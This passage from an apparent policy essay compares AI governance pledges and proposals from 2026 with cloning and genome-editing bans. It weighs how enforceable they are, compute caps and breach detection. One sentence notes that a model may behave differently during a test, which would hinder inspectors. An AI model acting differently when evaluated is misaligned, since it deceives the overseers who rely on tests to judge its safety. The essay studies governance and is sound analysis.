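The Dumfries House Principles, signed in early December 2026, have less backing. According to LaCasse, negotiations began two months earlier, when King Charles invited people involved in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit focused on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The companies that accepted the ten principles include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They pledge to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern the environment, fairness, prudence and human dignity.

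LaCasse found it unclear how far the principles bind the companies. The principles are unlikely to be legally binding, since a charity cannot regulate anyone and companies seldom intend such general language to be a contract. It would also be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to be prudent. The principles may matter as a public record of what the companies said about human control, particularly if a government later proposes a law on it.

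#### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants governments to make a similar promise. On 30 November he warned that AI was reaching a "tipping point" and might escape human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

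Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a bill. A reasonable argument for Burnham's order is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese and both countries belong to the G20, so an agreement there could influence companies that a British regulator would struggle to control.

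But the G20 works by consensus and does not make binding law. Britain could also spend the whole of 2027 negotiating with an American administration that opposes regulation, and end up with a text too general to put into a statute. Britain's experience with cloning suggests that it need not wait for an international agreement. Parliament banned reproductive cloning in 2001, when UN members were only beginning to discuss a treaty, which they never adopted. Parliament could at least give the AI Security Institute the power to demand access to models, and would not need other countries to agree.

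#### The New Delhi declaration

The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi has by far the most endorsements, with more than 80 countries supporting it. They include China and the United States, which had refused to sign the declaration from the previous summit in Paris. The governments endorsed broad aims such as wider access to AI, better skills, energy efficiency and trustworthy systems, and described the initiatives attached to the text as voluntary. They did not assign anyone to monitor what happened next. Floridi classes the declaration as substitutive.

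### What anyone can test yet

| | White House agreement | Dumfries House Principles | Manchester Compact | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2026 | Signed December 2026 | Proposed for 2027 | Endorsed February 2026 |
| Who makes the promise | Six companies | Several AI companies | G20 governments, if they agree | More than 80 countries |
| Deadlines | Two | None known | None yet | None |
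| Outside check | Auditor | None known | Independent checks proposed | None |
| Named overseer | Federal task force | None known | None yet | None |

None of these texts sets a penalty for non-compliance. No law is known to have adopted their wording, though it is too early to count that against them. The News International reported that California had passed a law on standards for AI audits by the end of September, so even a later law requiring audits might reflect California's influence more than the White House's.

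The first evidence about conduct should be available in January 2027, and only for the White House agreement. Anyone will then be able to ask the six companies whom they hired and what they announced.

It will be harder to tell whether the agreement changed what companies do, because some of the signatories were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, used outside testers before it signed, and SB 53 already requires large developers' frameworks to cover outside testing. The most informative cases will be the companies that have the most to change, such as xAI and Meta, whose oversight arrangements the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticised. If xAI has a working safety team by the new year, or an independent committee of Meta's board reviews the company's controls in January, the agreement will be a likely cause.

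## How far cloning and genome editing resemble AI

A ban on reproductive cloning is easier to write and to obey than a rule for frontier AI. Few people want a cloned child, trying to produce one would be dangerous, and a statute can describe the forbidden act in a sentence. AI developers, by contrast, have paying customers, and nobody has yet defined which models they must not build. A rule for AI would be easier to enforce in one important way, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and they need large data centres to do it.

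### Did the biological norms restrain anyone?

Scientists have been able to clone human embryos since 2013. Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, found it surprising that nobody had since announced a plan to produce a cloned baby. Several people had announced such plans in the first years after Dolly, before the technique worked in humans. Many countries have never banned cloning, so the law alone can't explain the lack of announcements since 2013.

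The simplest explanation is that cloning is too dangerous. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* that the live birth rate with conventional methods is only 1% to 3% for most mammals. They transferred 484 cloned rhesus monkey embryos into 96 surrogate mothers, and the only infant born alive died within a day. When they replaced the cells that form the placenta with cells from a normally fertilised embryo, they produced one healthy monkey. *Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* reports results from many more embryos.

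| Animal | Cloned embryos transferred | Live births | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 18,649 | 243 | 97 clinically healthy |
| Long-tailed macaque, 2018 | About 80 | 2 | First monkeys cloned by Dolly's method |
| Rhesus monkey, standard method | 484 | 1 | Died within a day |
| Rhesus monkey, replaced placental cells | 11 | 1 | Alive after two years |

If cloning succeeded in humans only as often as the standard method does in rhesus monkeys, a doctor would need dozens of women to produce a cloned child, and nearly all of them would miscarry or never become pregnant.

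There is also little sign of demand. When Gallup first asked Americans about human cloning in 2001, 7% called it morally acceptable. In May 2026, 9% did, and 86% called it wrong. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports similarly low acceptance across party lines. Researchers lost much of their interest in cloned embryos after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka showed how to return ordinary cells to an embryo-like state. Greely told Live Science, in *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, that skin cells could now be used instead. Public disapproval does not rule out demand, though, since a clinic needs only a few customers, and Greely points out that there are still grieving parents and egocentric billionaires who might want cloning.

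A counterargument is that bans and stigma kept money, clinics and researchers away from human cloning, so nobody did the work that might have made it safer. Animal cloning gives this argument some support. Companies in several countries sell cloned livestock, polo horses and pets. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments raised the success rate in mice and cattle from 7% or less to about 23%.

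Regulators have also stopped at least one attempt, when the FDA shut down a West Virginia laboratory run by Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlian religious sect. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas and announced a cloned baby, but did not let anyone test the child. Scientists also have reputations to protect. Futurism quotes the Chinese researchers who cloned monkeys as saying that "social ethics would by no means allow" the same in humans. Greely thinks He Jiankui's prison sentence may have discouraged ambitious young scientists.

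Danger and low demand explain the absence of human cloning better than the bans do. Researchers were free to improve the technique on monkeys, but their results still would not justify trying it on a woman. The bans probably deterred a few reckless people, which may have been enough when so few wanted to try.

Heritable editing is a better test because investors are interested in it. Undark (2026) reported that three start-ups were considering it in 2025. Two have since closed, citing money and internal conflict, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The Center's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that one of the two, Bootstrap Bio, may have planned trials in Honduras to avoid American rules. If so, the rules at least complicated its plans, though neither company blamed them for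 its closure.

### Defining the act and detecting a breach

In 2001 Representative Brian Kerns proposed a one-sentence ban on cloning. The New Atlantis quotes the bill, which prohibited anyone from carrying out a cloning procedure with the intent of implanting the result in a uterus. Some cloning laws do not cover newer methods. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* describes a proposal by Bernard Lo and colleagues to close these gaps. Like Kerns's bill, their proposal would prohibit implantation, which is a physical event that happens at a particular time and place.

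The point at which work becomes dangerous is harder to identify in AI than in cloning or genome editing. Legislators worry about what a model can do, and tests measure that imperfectly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends limiting the computation used in training. The paper accepts that computation is only a proxy for risk. The proxy also becomes less accurate as developers learn to build capable models with less computation, so the paper recommends that an expert panel keep revising the limit. Because dangerous models are hard to define, a binding ban on them is less likely, and duties to write plans and reports are more attractive to legislators.

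Whether anyone would notice a breach depends on the rule. A laboratory could confirm that a child was cloned by comparing the child's DNA with the donor's. An edited child is harder to identify, and He Jiankui kept his project secret until after the twins were born. A very large training run may be easier to find than either, because it needs many advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, argues that governments can track these chips largely because manufacturing them is complex and centralised.

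An inspector could not detect a dangerous capability as readily as computation, especially if the model behaves differently during a test. Because computation is easier to detect, a binding limit on it is more likely to work, and so to be worth enacting. The difficulty of detecting capabilities counts against a binding limit on them.

### Who could break the rule, and what they would gain

The small number of frontier AI developers makes non-binding agreements more likely to become enforceable. A legislature can hold hearings with all of them, and a regulator can learn how each one works. Far more organisations could attempt embryo editing, which is why the Japanese panel worried about private fertility clinics.

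This advantage may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI if they came to think it necessary. Under its plan, all large clusters of AI chips would move into monitored data centres, but companies could keep running existing models. If someone built a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor small clusters that could run it. They could then face many more potential violators than a fertility regulator does.

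AI's commercial and military value makes non-binding agreements on it less likely to become enforceable, and this is the largest difference between the two fields. Countries that banned human cloning gave up no weapons and hardly any income. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers the possibility that AI could raise economic output by several orders of magnitude, and notes that there is little record of governments regulating technologies that could raise it even tenfold, since few if any have existed. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention already make allowance for AI's military value by excluding defence.

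### Licences, moral agreement and speed

Governments already supervised the people who might clone or edit a child. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* describes several layers of control, including professional standards, ethics review, oversight of clinical trials and limits on funding. A legislature could add a ban to this system, and a Chinese court could convict He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence. An engineer in the United States or Europe needs no licence to train a model. Without such a system, a non-binding AI agreement is less likely to become enforceable, or will at least take longer, because a government has to set up supervision as well as write the rule.

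Banking offers a possible substitute. Al Ramiah and colleagues want cloud companies to verify the identity and purposes of customers who rent large amounts of computation, much as banks must with theirs. They note that the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for failures in its customer checks, which shows that such duties can carry serious penalties.

Moral agreement is also weaker for AI than for reproductive cloning, which hardly any government defended. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polls in which 61% of Americans believed that AI poses risks to humanity and about 60% of respondents supported a six-month pause. But people who object to AI because they fear an accident may drop the objection once a developer seems careful, whereas most people who think cloning is wrong would presumably still think so if it were safe.

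A ban on dangerous models would also prohibit useful work, because the same training can make a model better at both medicine and weapons design. The cloning treaty failed over a similar overlap between reproductive and research cloning. Weak moral agreement makes a general ban on frontier development less likely, but it matters less for rules against particular abuses that most people already condemn.

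AI's speed of change makes a lasting statute less likely. Seventeen years passed between the birth of Dolly and the first cloned human embryos, and another five before anyone used the same method to clone a monkey. Japan could spend more than seven years on its editing law without any clinic being known to offer the procedure in the meantime. By contrast, Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train leading AI models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years. A legislature that worked at Japan's pace would be regulating models no longer in use. The EU's combination of a general duty and a code that experts can revise suits AI better than a detailed statute.

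### Precedents for holding back a technology

Some writers find the biological record more encouraging. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists human cloning and genetic manipulation among valuable technologies that people have developed much more slowly than they could have, because of concerns about safety or ethics. Countries did this without an explicit agreement, even though, in Grace's view, genetic manipulation would have made them more competitive. The list also includes nuclear energy and vaccines against strep A, which the FDA kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think, and that people who recognise that an AI system would probably destroy them have no more reason to build it than any other useless machine.

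Matthijs Maas reaches a similar conclusion about the past in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). For example, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has also compiled a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper investigation. He warns that abandoned technologies are easy to overlook, and that people often assume afterwards that these technologies would never have worked. That is a good reason not to attribute the absence of human clones to biology alone, but it is just as easy to assume that a technology was deliberately restrained when it was simply unprofitable.

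One of Maas's examples suggests that very little law can deter investors. For centuries nobody developed mechanised sawmills in England, because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas is nevertheless cautious about AI. Restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Human cloning fits the first and last conditions well, but AI fits them poorly, since developers can sell each model they build on the way to a more powerful one.

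Baltimore and Lovell-Badge have doubts about what the genome editing summit statements achieved, but they still recommend that scientific leaders propose guiding principles for AI in research. They offer these as an interim step and accept that AI may need stricter governance. Their recommendation is consistent with their doubts if principles mainly help scientists judge conduct, as the 2015 statement helped the organisers in Hong Kong. But because their proposal concerns AI in research, it gives no reason to expect that principles would stop a company from releasing a profitable model.

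Al Ramiah and colleagues look instead to export controls and to the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which have inspectors. They think voluntary measures will not suffice for frontier AI because the incentives to break them are too strong, though soft law could help governments start cooperating. Arms control fits AI's military value better than cloning does, but its history is mixed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. One work it reviews argues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

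### Agreeing on a limit and on how it ends

At the UN, delegates disagreed about how long a cloning ban should last, as well as about its scope and enforcement, according to a presentation by the law professor Gary Marchant (2016). Negotiators of an AI agreement would also have to decide how long it should last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on arms control and the environment and found that none specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The treaties mainly covered withdrawal by individual states.

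Finke imagines an agreement in which NATO's members and China cap, for a fixed period, the computation used to train a model. An organisation created at the start would then specify when development could safely go further. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took roughly that long. With a longer notice period, a country outside the agreement might catch up before the signatories were free to respond.

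The biological texts give two ways to end a limit, after a set time or once certain conditions are met. In 2002 the US National Academies recommended an enforceable ban on reproductive cloning, to be reconsidered within five years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The end of a fixed period is easy to verify, but Finke warns that AI developers could spend the period preparing to speed ahead when it ended. The 2015 summit statement's conditions, safety and societal consensus, bear more directly on whether a limit should end. But they are harder to verify, and AI companies would have a strong financial reason to say that they had been met.

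Governments also need a reason to sign. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a moratorium on superintelligence and finds that the moratorium serves a state's own interests once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough relative to other factors. If so, states could agree on a limit out of fear, without sharing a moral view.

One country's clones would not have threatened another, so the cloning record offers little evidence on how countries handle a technology that could. For the same reason, a country gave up little by banning cloning on its own. Marchant quotes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's view that "national-level regulation must come first", which is largely what happened with cloning. A country that limited frontier AI alone would give up much more, since its rivals could go on developing it.

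### The AI rules most and least like a cloning ban

The closest AI equivalents to a cloning ban are the narrow prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The best match is the ban on building facial-recognition databases from indiscriminately collected pictures. A company either built such a database or didn't, the database is evidence of a breach, and most AI companies can obey the ban at little cost. The ban on social scoring is a weaker match because an official has to judge whether someone's treatment was justified.

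A cap on training computation is about as easy to define as a ban on implanting a cloned embryo. But few people think a large training run is wrong in itself, as many do about cloning, and the companies a cap would restrain have the most to lose from it.

Among AI rules, duties to keep a model's risks acceptable are the least like a cloning ban. They include the Seoul promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks cannot be kept acceptable, the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks, and the controls in the White House agreement of 2026. Each requires a judgement about harm that has not happened yet, and the developer usually makes that judgement first. The voluntary procedure for hazardous chemicals is a closer precedent for them than cloning, because it covered products that companies wanted to sell and used a list that officials could extend.
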